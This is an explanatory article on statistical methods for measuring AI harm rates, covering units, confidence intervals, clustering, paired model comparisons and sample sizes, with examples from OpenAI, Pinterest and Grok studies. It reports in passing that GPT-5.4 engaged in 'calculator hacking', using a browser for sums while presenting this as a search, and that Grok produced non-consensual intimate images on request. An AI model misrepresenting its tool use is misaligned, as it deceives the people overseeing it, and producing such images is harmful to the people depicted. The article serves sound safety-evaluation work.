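# Sampling and annotation design for stable harm-rate measurement in AI evaluations

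## What a harm rate is and why repeated measurements differ

A harm rate is the share of a stated population of units (responses, conversations, users or views) that meets a stated definition of harm. AI developers use harm rates to decide whether a model is ready for release and whether an update made it safer. Outside researchers use them to judge how much damage a system does once people are using it. To measure a harm rate, an evaluator collects items, usually prompts paired with the system's responses. Human annotators or a language model, called a judge model, then label each item as harmful or harmless, and the evaluator divides the number of items labeled harmful by the total.

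Two teams can measure the same system in the same month and get harm rates that differ severalfold, and one team can repeat its own measurement and get a different rate even though the system hasn't changed. Some of this variation is due to chance. The rest comes from who or what the team sampled, who labelled the sample, and how the team turned the labels into a rate.

### What the fraction leaves open

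A harm rate means nothing until the evaluator has fixed the population, the unit counted, the weighting and the definition of harm. The image-sharing platform Pinterest does this explicitly. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates, every day, the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. The population is every piece of content that received at least one view that day. For each piece j, Cⱼ is its number of views, and Yⱼ is 1 if the piece breaks the policy as worded on that day and 0 if it does not. The harm rate is then

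θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Setting every Cⱼ to 1 in the formula gives the share of pieces instead of the share of views. The two results can be very different even with the same labels, because one piece may get a million views and another a handful.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a chatbot answers questions publicly on a social network. In one day, 100 users have 200 conversations with it, it writes 1,000 responses, and other people view those responses 50,000 times. Annotators mark ten responses as harmful. These ten come from four conversations involving three users. Nine of them got 20 views each, and the tenth spread and got 2,320.

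| Unit counted | Total in the log | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Conversation | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| User | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| View | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

All four rates are correct. The rates per conversation and per user are higher than the rate per response because a single harmful response is enough to count the whole conversation or user. For the same reason, a rate per user grows with the length of the window. More people will have met at least one harmful response over a month than over a day, even if the chatbot is no worse. The rate per view depends almost entirely on one post. Without it, that rate falls from 5% to about 0.4%, while the rate per response falls only from 1% to 0.9%.

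Even when the unit is fixed, the denominator can differ. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), a study of content filters, reports two rates with the same numerator, the number of harmful responses that reached the user. One divides by all responses shown and the other by all user turns. A filter that blocks many harmless responses raises the first rate but doesn't change the second.

The harm rate also depends on population and definition in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), which measured how often Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced non-consensual intimate images on request. Of 51,477 public image-generation conversations, 50,041 still had retrievable images, and the researchers confirmed 1,526 cases among them, or 3.05%. In 57 of those cases the requester claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding them lowers the rate only slightly,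 to 2.94%. The 1,436 conversations with missing images could change the rate more. Over the full set, it would be 3.0% if none of them was abusive and 5.8% if all of them were. The upper figure is an extreme, but posters and platforms have more reason to take down abusive pictures than harmless ones, so the missing conversations are unlikely to resemble the rest.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

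The best-known published rates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Some users fall into more than one category, so the shares can't be added together to get a total.

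The psychosis figures use the same definition but different units, and the rate per user is seven times the rate per message. If both figures cover the same week, the average affected user sends about a seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sends in total. The true ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 4 to 15, because the printed 0.01% is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. It is also unclear from the post whether "messages" includes ChatGPT's own.

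The two figures for suicide use different definitions, so dividing one by the other is not useful. OpenAI's user figure, 0.15% of weekly users, covers people whose conversations include *explicit* indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Its message figure, 0.05% of messages, is broader because it covers explicit *or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

A small share of a large population can still be many people. Irina Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Of those users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) collects estimates of 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and roughly 850 million that December, so a harm rate could have halved over the year while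 the number of people affected rose.

All of these shares describe the state of users, not how often ChatGPT answered such users badly. OpenAI reported only relative changes in bad answers in live traffic, such as a 65% reduction in responses that fell short of its guidelines in difficult mental health conversations.

OpenAI's later posts on the subject do not update the shares. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new user count of more than 900 million a week but no new prevalence. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports relative gains on hard internal tests, such as a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) gives absolute rates for live traffic, but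 they measure unacceptable responses by the model rather than the prevalence of such conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the study found 5.2 per 100,000 responses in the mental health category, 3.7 for self-harm and 32.1 for emotional reliance. Dividing the 5.2 by the earlier 0.01% of messages (10 per 100,000) would not give the share of such conversations that the model mishandles, because the two figures come from different models, slices of traffic and definitions.

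### What would happen on a second try

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's traffic, collects one response to each and finds 20 harmful ones, a rate of 2%. Another 1,000 prompts might have produced 16, or 25. If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, the estimates would vary around an average. Bias is the difference between that average and the true rate. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of the error due to chance, about 0.4 percentage points in this example. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Here it runs from roughly 1% to 3%, though small rates need a more careful formula than the one used here.

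A bigger sample shrinks the standard error but does not reduce bias. If the labeller consistently mistakes dark humour for threats, a million items will produce a very narrow confidence interval around an incorrect harm rate.

How much a harm rate is expected to vary also depends on which parts of the procedure the evaluator imagines repeating. Many evaluations use the same set of prompts every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes treating these questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, and reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. It splits the score on each question into an average part, which is fixed for that question, and a random part, which changes from one response to the next. For a harm rate, the average part is the chance that a response to that prompt is harmful.

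Suppose two chatbots each have a 2% harm rate on the same 1,000 prompts. The first always fails on the same 20 prompts and never on the rest, while the second has a 2% chance of failing on any prompt. If the evaluator reruns the test, the first chatbot will produce 20 harmful responses every time, and the second will typically produce between 16 and 24. On fresh draws of prompts, however, both counts would vary by the same amount, so steady results on a fixed set are poor evidence of what a different set would show.

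The super-population assumption is safe when the prompts are a random sample of traffic. If someone wrote the prompts by hand or chose them because models fail on them, the standard error refers to a hypothetical population of similar prompts. The result then doesn't estimate the harm rate in ordinary use, however carefully the standard error is calculated.

### Hard prompts and ordinary use

OpenAI's October 2025 figures also include this second kind of rate. On more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its test sets around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

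Such selection can distort the measured improvement as well as the measured harm rate. Failures on the mental health test fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a cut of 65% in live traffic. For emotional reliance, the cut was 94% on the test and an estimated 80% or so in live traffic. Some of the apparent gain may arise because an old model will look bad on a collection of old models' failures. For suicide and self-harm, however, the cut was slightly smaller on the test than in live traffic, at 61% compared with an estimated 65%.

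Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's failure rates on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that had previously induced bad responses. They also list the rates later observed in live use, so the two levels can be compared.

| Category (GPT-5.4) | Unsafe on hard prompts | Unsafe per 100,000 responses in live use | Hard-prompt rate ÷ live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
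| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single factor converts one column into the other. Failures are far more common for violence than for sexual content on the hard prompts, but far less common in use. For non-violent wrongdoing, a perfect score on the hard prompts went with about 11 bad responses per 100,000 in use.

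In a study by Williams and colleagues, hard prompts were close to chance at showing whether a new model was better or worse than the last. Across three successive releases and nine categories, the prompts got the direction of change right in 16 of 27 cases, and in 7 of the 13 where the live rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The study's own method got 12 of those 13 right. It takes a representative sample of recent conversations, removes the old model's last response from each, and has the new model write another.

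Hard prompts are still useful for testing how a model handles difficult cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends them for severe harms that are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary traffic. However, the harm rate on hard prompts does not measure how prevalent a harm is in ordinary traffic.

### One item on its way to the rate

Error can enter at every step between the prompt and the published figure, sometimes as variance and sometimes as bias.

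Repeated measurements differ partly because each uses a different random sample of prompts, and an ordinary standard error captures this variance. Prompts that can never be sampled are a source of bias. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people ask riskier things in temporary chats, the resulting rates are too low for ChatGPT as a whole. Rates also depend on when the prompts are sampled. In the same study, rates for a typical category changed more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) during those periods.

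Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful response once and a harmless one the next time. The test environment may also differ from the real one. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. Before looking at the live data, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that gap to differences between their simulated setting and the live one.

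Labeling also makes repeated measurements differ. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, so the label on roughly a quarter of responses depended on which clinician read them. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out, so the harm rate may not change, but if one clinician is consistently stricter than another, their rates can differ by as much as about 25 percentage points.

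When a harm is rare, false positives (harmless items marked as harmful) distort the measured rate more than missed cases do, because there are far more harmless items to mislabel. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content truly breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false positives and the measured rate nearly doubles. OpenAI's figures are in this range. If 0.07% of users truly showed signs of psychosis or mania and the detection system also flagged 0.05% of unaffected users, the published figure would be 0.12%. OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that "even small differences" in measurement "can have a significant impact". It accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, but it does not publish how often it makes either error, so outsiders cannot correct for them.

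When several people label each item, the harm rate depends on how their labels are combined. Imagine 1,000 items with three annotators each. Exactly one annotator marks harm on 100 items, exactly two do on 30, and all three do on 10. The harm rate is 14% if one vote is enough, 4% by majority and 1% if the vote must be unanimous. In the Grok study, an automated detector flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3%, and manual review of those cut the figure to 3.05%. Because the reviewers checked only flagged conversations, they could remove false alarms but not find cases the detector had missed.

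Finally, measurements can differ because of arithmetic errors. An evaluator can apply the wrong weights, use the wrong denominator or miscopy a number. Williams and colleagues discovered that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. That error, a factor of 3.6, was larger than 24 of the 27 changes in harmful content that they measured between one model and the next.

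## Intervals and sample sizes for small rates

An evaluator labels 2,000 responses, each to a different prompt drawn at random, and finds 20 harmful ones. The harm rate is 1%. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent items is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which comes to 0.22 percentage points here. The textbook 95% interval, known as the normal or Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.56% to 1.44%. With 20 harms that is roughly right, but the method gets much worse as the number of harms falls.

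### Four intervals for the same count

The normal interval's standard error is calculated from the observed rate. If a sample happens to contain too few harms, the observed rate is too low and the interval is also too narrow. If the sample contains none, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the true rate is zero.

The Wilson interval works backwards from the possible true rates. For each one, it uses the standard error that would apply if that rate were correct, and it keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors from the observed one. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

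[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 harms in 2,000 items, the Wilson interval runs from 0.65% to 1.54%. It extends further above the observed 1% than below it, because a true rate above 1% could produce 20 harms more easily than a rate equally far below. The midpoint is the rate the evaluator would get after adding about two harmful and two harmless items. The Agresti–Coull interval is a simplified version that adds those four items and then applies the normal-approximation formula.

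The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the true rate at which 20 or more harms would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 20 or fewer would occur equally rarely. The interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian and starts from a prior, usually that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After x harms in n items, the probability distribution for the true rate is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x, and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. A uniform prior is unrealistic for a rare harm, but it only adds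 the equivalent of one harmful and one harmless item to the sample, so it matters little unless the sample contains very few harms.

| Method | 20 harms in 2,000 | 2 harms in 200 | 0 harms in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.56 to 1.44% | −0.38 to 2.38% | 0 to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.65 to 1.54% | 0.27 to 3.57% | 0 to 0.38% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.61 to 1.54% | 0.12 to 3.57% | 0 to 0.37% |
| Beta posterior | 0.65 to 1.54% | 0.31 to 3.55% | 0.003 to 0.37% |

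All four methods assume that every item had the same chance of selection and that every label is correct, so weighted samples and labels from error-prone judge models require other formulas.

### How often the intervals are right

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* set the earlier standard for language model evaluations. It recommends the normal interval, together with clustered standard errors, repeated sampling of answers, paired comparisons and a calculation of sample size in advance. Later work mainly qualifies the first of these. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for test sets with thousands of questions but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent draws approximately normal.)

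One simulation study drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, it simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also contained the true rate less often than they should. Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals stayed close to their stated coverage.

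The 2.5-point shortfall comes from simulations in which few of the rates were near 1%. At a true rate of 1%, 37% of samples of 100 items contain no harm, and each of those gives a normal interval of zero width. Calculated from the binomial formula, coverage is 63% for the normal interval, 92% for Wilson and the Beta posterior, and 98% for Clopper-Pearson. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) calculates that with about 600 items, the normal interval's coverage is 93.1% at a true rate of 1%, 45.2% at 0.1% and 5.8% at 0.01%.

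Wilson intervals can also cover the true rate less often than their nominal level. Their coverage is lowest, at about 84%, when the expected number of harms in the sample is just under 0.18. Most such samples contain no harm, but a single harm puts the whole interval above the true rate. At these low rates, a Wilson interval that misses the true rate usually makes the system look more harmful than it is, while a normal interval that misses usually makes it look safer. Wilson is therefore a sensible default, and Clopper-Pearson is worth its extra width when someone needs guaranteed coverage.

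Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already found that textbook rules for when the normal interval is safe "cannot be trusted". They recommend the Wilson interval or a Beta posterior with a slightly different prior for small samples, and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. Some AI evaluations now follow this advice. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes Wilson intervals for the success rates of AI agents, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses them for rates of unsafe responses. The second paper also reports a rate among answered prompts only, for which n is the number of answers.

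McGrath and Burke add that the choice of method matters less once the sample is big enough to be useful. They measure precision by the relative margin of error, which is the interval's half-width divided by the rate, and suggest keeping it between 10% and 50%. In that range, all four methods they test (the normal, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull intervals) perform similarly. But at a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval needs about 2,600 items to keep its coverage within one percentage point of 95% and its margin below half the rate. The normal interval needs about 8,000, and Clopper-Pearson needs about 10,000, mainly because its coverage is too high.

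### When the test finds no harm

If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n independent items are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no harms, the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance equals 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. After zero harms in 1,000 items, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

The limits in the table are higher, at 0.37% or 0.38%, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper side. Either a one-sided or a two-sided limit is acceptable as long as the evaluator says which it is.

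By the same rule, an evaluator needs about 3,000 items without a single harm to show that a rate is below 0.1%. If one harm turns up, the evaluator needs about 4,700 items. Showing that a rate is below 5.2 per 100,000, OpenAI's live rate of unacceptable responses in the mental health category, would take about 58,000 responses without a harm.

A test that finds no harmful responses also gives no evidence that the harm rate is above zero. In an experiment from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), sampling from a model produced no harmful responses, so the Clopper-Pearson lower limit was zero. Raising that limit requires at least one harmful response, and a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 3/p items, where p is the true harm rate.

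### Items that are not independent

A thousand responses to 100 prompts tell an evaluator less than a thousand responses to different prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in the labels that lies between clusters. It is 0 if two responses to one prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if all responses to a prompt get the same label. With m items in each cluster, the design effect is

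1 + (m − 1)ρ

The evaluator multiplies the variance by the design effect, or divides the sample size by it to get the effective sample size. For 200 prompts with 10 responses each and a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 2,000 responses give about as much precision as 540 independent ones. If 20 of the 2,000 responses are harmful, the Wilson interval runs from 0.44% to 2.25% with n = 540, compared with 0.65% to 1.54% with n = 2,000.

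An evaluator who has the individual labels does not need to estimate ρ separately. For each cluster, the evaluator adds up the differences between the labels (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and the overall rate. The evaluator then squares these totals, adds the squares together, takes the square root, and divides by n to get the clustered standard error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounting for clusters raises the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and barely changes it on RACE-H, another reading test.

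Clustered standard errors are less reliable when clusters are few. In the clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters kept its stated coverage at all four sample sizes, and they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian alternative. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tests a non-Bayesian correction that multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)² before using it in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula. Here t is the t-distribution's equivalent of 1.96, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. The correction reduces the effective sample size by about 25% with 10 clusters, 12% with 20 and 1% with 200. In Anglin's simulation of 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, it raised the coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval from 93.0% to 94.7%.

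Prompts can also be clustered, because several may come from the same user or from one template with the details changed. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of templated school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates. In the second case the ordinary interval was no wider, and it contained the true score only about half the time. A safety test that rewords the same ten attacks has the same structure, although these results are for mathematics scores rather than harm rates.

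Even a small correlation matters in a large cluster. For coding tasks from the same software repository, Qiu's typical correlation was 0.037. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, that gives a design effect of 1.7. The simple formula is only approximate when a test uses a large share of the available sources. On GSM-Symbolic, it understated the growth of the standard deviation by 13 to 21% because the comparison sample of 100 templates had already used much of the pool.

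A sample with only a handful of clusters contains too little information about how much clusters differ. Qiu therefore takes the correlation ρ from a pilot or earlier test results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage on the concentrated designs to between 93% and 98%. The correlation depends on the model as well as the test, so an evaluator should re-estimate it once the new results are in. If the same annotators or judge models label many items, their habits also make the labels correlated, and a mixed model is needed to separate this effect from that of the clusters.

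### More prompts or more responses per prompt

With k prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, however many responses the evaluator collects. For 200 prompts and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the limit is about 667.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Items | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 541 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 637 |
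| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,538 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Adding new prompts is therefore better when they cost nothing extra, for example when the evaluator draws them from a traffic log. Collecting several responses per prompt makes sense when an expert needs an hour to write each prompt. If a new prompt costs c times as much as generating and labelling one more response, the most efficient number of responses per prompt is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, that is about 5 when c is 10, and 1 or 2 when c is 1.

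The choice between more prompts and more responses per prompt also depends on how a system's failures are spread across prompts. If a chatbot always fails on the same few prompts and never on the rest, ρ is 1 and a second response to the same prompt adds no information. When it is equally likely to fail on every prompt, ρ is 0 and another response is as informative as another prompt. An evaluator can find out which kind of system they have by collecting a few repeated responses in a pilot, provided the pilot contains some harms.

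Sampling more responses per prompt is also the right choice when the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of prompts, such as past failures that a developer has promised to fix. All the chance variation then comes from the responses.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words) to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions. It may also hide rare harms altogether. A model that gives a harmful response 2% of the time may never give one when it always picks the likeliest next word.

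### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A developer runs an old model and a new one on the same 2,000 prompts, collecting one response per prompt from each model. The old model gives 40 harmful responses (2.0%) and the new one gives 26 (1.3%). Both models respond harmfully to 18 of the prompts, only the old one does on another 22, and only the new one does on another 8.

Treating the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 0.40 points. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.09 to 1.49 points, so the new model might be no better. But the prompts on which the models agree say nothing about which is safer. If b is the number of prompts where only the old model fails and c the number where only the new one does, the difference is (b − c)/n and its paired standard error is

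SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 0.27 points, and an interval from 0.16 to 1.24 points. The improvement is now clear, with no additional data.

Like other normal intervals, paired intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable when the numbers are small. Bowyer and colleagues find that, on small test sets, they contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level, and recommend a Bayesian version. A simple exact check is to treat each of the 30 prompts where the models disagree as a fair coin toss, as it would be if the models were equally safe. A split of 22 to 8 or more uneven, in either direction, would then happen about 1.6% of the time.

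Pairing helps most when the same prompts tend to draw harmful responses from both models. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. If harmful responses occur at random across prompts, pairing helps little. With several responses per prompt, the evaluator should average each model's labels within a prompt before taking the differences.

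Checking whether two published intervals overlap is a poor substitute for either method. In the example, the Wilson intervals of 1.47% to 2.71% and 0.89% to 1.90% overlap even though the paired comparison shows a difference. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that two 95% intervals that only just touch give a p-value of about 0.006, which means that if the models were equal, a gap at least that large would occur in about 0.6% of repetitions.

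### Choosing the sample size

Before collecting anything, the evaluator should decide what is the smallest change worth detecting, such as one that would alter a release decision. The evaluator also has to choose the power, which is the chance of detecting a change of that size if it is real. The usual choice is 80%, with a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. For a paired test, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the number of prompts as

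n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest change worth detecting, and ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' average results. The two σ² terms are the variances among responses to the same prompt, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per prompt. With one response from each model, the bracket reduces to d − δ², where d is the share of prompts on which exactly one model fails.

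Suppose the old model's harm rate is 2% and the developer wants to detect a fall to 1% in the new model. Testing the models on separate sets of prompts takes about 2,300 prompts per model. If both models are tested on the same prompts, about 1,600 are enough when both fail on the same 0.5% of them, and about 800 are enough when the new model fails only where the old one did. The 800-prompt test would produce only about eight disagreements between the models, so it would be wise to check that sample size by simulation.

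Small improvements in small rates are far more expensive to detect. These are the approximate numbers of independent items needed for each model on separate prompts:

| Current harm rate | To detect a cut by half | To detect a cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,300 | 17,300 |
| 1% | 4,700 | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 353,000 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates that detecting a change of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions, assuming ω² is 1/9 and responses to the same question don't vary. It concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. That advice suits test scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, but a 3-point change is larger than a harm rate of 2%.

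If the number of prompts is already fixed, the evaluator can solve the formula for the minimum detectable change. With 2,000 shared prompts and disagreement on 1.5% of them, the minimum is about 0.77 percentage points. A real fall from 2% to 1.5% would usually go undetected, so a result of "no significant difference" would not show that the models are equally safe. Collecting more responses per prompt can also lower the minimum. In one worked example with 198 questions and ω² again set at 1/9, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers it from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

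To measure a single rate rather than a change, the evaluator can choose a sample size based on how many harms the sample is expected to contain. McGrath and Burke's formula implies about 15 expected harms for a margin of half the rate, 96 for a fifth and 384 for a tenth. At a harm rate of 1%, that means about 1,500, 9,500 and 38,000 items. In all these calculations, the sample size has to be multiplied by the design effect if the sample is clustered.

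### What a plus or minus can mean

In a harm rate reported as "1.0% ± 0.2", the ± 0.2 could be one standard error, which gives a range that covers the true rate only about 68% of the time. It could also mark a 95% interval, in which case the standard error is about half as large. Arawjo finds that AI developers who show error bars mostly plot a single standard error and often don't label it. Scale AI, a company that publishes model rankings, prints an unexplained ± beside its averages. Anthropic described one set of bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they were standard errors or intervals. Taken literally, resampling within problems keeps the set of problems fixed, so the bars would omit the uncertainty from choosing those problems rather than others.

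If the publication gives the sample size, a reader can often work out what a ± figure means. The standard error of a small rate p, measured on n independent items, is close to √(p/n), which is 0.22 percentage points for a rate of 1% and 2,000 items. In that case, ± 0.2 is probably one standard error and ± 0.4 is probably a 95% interval. Writing the ± figure as a percentage adds another ambiguity, since "± 10%" on a 1% rate might mean a tenth of a percentage point or ten percentage points.

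For rare harms, a single ± is misleading even when labeled, because the interval should extend further above the estimate than below it. Printing both ends with the counts is clearer, for example "1.0% (95% Wilson interval 0.65 to 1.54%; 20 of 2,000 responses, one per prompt)".

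## Finding out where the variation comes from

An evaluator measures the same chatbot four times. Each round uses 2,000 fresh prompts from the traffic log, one response to each, and the same labelling instructions. The evaluator finds 12, 20, 38 and 18 harmful responses, which gives measured harm rates of 0.6%, 1.0%, 1.9% and 0.9%. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot has not changed. Before looking for a cause, the evaluator should check whether chance alone could explain the differences.

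### A test for excess variation

Over the four rounds, 88 of 8,000 responses are harmful, a pooled rate p of 1.1%. If every round had this true rate, the number of harms per round would average 22 and have a variance of np(1 − p), which is also about 22. The actual counts differ from 22 by −10, −2, 16 and −4. The squares of these differences add up to 376, and dividing by 3 (one fewer than the number of rounds) gives an observed variance of 125. The chi-square statistic compares the two variances:

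χ² = Σ (xᵣ − nᵣp)² / (nᵣp(1 − p))

Here xᵣ is the number of harms in round r and nᵣ the number of items. The result is about 17 on 3 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 0.06% of the time, so something other than chance is contributing to the variation.

Subtracting 22 from 125 leaves an excess variance of about 103, or a standard deviation of about 10 harms. The standard error of a single round is therefore about 0.56 percentage points, not the 0.23 that the usual formula gives. But four rounds are too few to estimate the variance precisely, and the 95% interval for the total variance runs from about 40 to 1,700.

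The test assumes that the items within a round are independent. If they are clustered, the evaluator should divide the statistic by the design effect. In the earlier example of 200 prompts with 10 responses each, dividing by the design effect of 3.7 would reduce the statistic to 4.7, which is unremarkable. Reusing the same prompts in every round, by contrast, makes the counts vary less than the formula predicts, so the test can miss a real problem.

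A low chi-square is weak evidence that there is no variation beyond chance. With four rounds, the test has an 80% chance of detecting excess variation only if the true variance is about eight times the variance expected by chance. That ratio falls to about three with ten rounds and about two with 30, which is how many a company that measures daily, as Pinterest does, collects in a month.

The test also narrows down the cause. If items are independent, the chance variance of 22 already includes randomness in individual responses and labels, however erratic the chatbot or the labeller is. The excess must come from something that moves many items in a round together, such as a stricter annotator, a reworded judge prompt, a batch of similar prompts or a change to the system. In the example, the third round is the obvious place to start, because the other three are consistent with chance.

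### Diagnostic runs

If the evaluator has kept the responses, the most useful first step is to shuffle all 8,000 together and have one labeller label them again. Shuffling spreads any change in the labeller's strictness across all the rounds. If the new counts are 19, 21, 24 and 20, the chi-square statistic drops to 0.7, so the original labelling caused the excess. If the third round still has nearly 38 harms, its responses really were worse, and the evaluator should check the prompts and the system.

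In further runs, the evaluator can change one part of the measurement at a time by relabelling the same responses, changing the labeller, regenerating responses to the same prompts, or redrawing the prompts. Regenerated responses need new labels, so their variance includes labelling noise. Redrawn prompts need new responses and new labels, so their variance includes noise from both. Suppose the count has a variance of 4 when the same responses are relabelled, 12 when responses are regenerated and 22 when prompts are redrawn. Subtracting each variance from the next shows that labelling contributes 4, the responses 8 and the choice of prompts 10.

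**Relabelling with the same labeller** measures how consistent the labeller is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models scored the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and the judges' inconsistency for the other 44.7%. These were quality scores, which leave more room for small changes than a choice between harmful and harmless.

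A technical fault can make a judge model look perfectly consistent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) repeated requests to judge models, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies because the service was returning stored answers. The measured noise was zero. Anand noticed the fault only because the copies carried the same response identifier.

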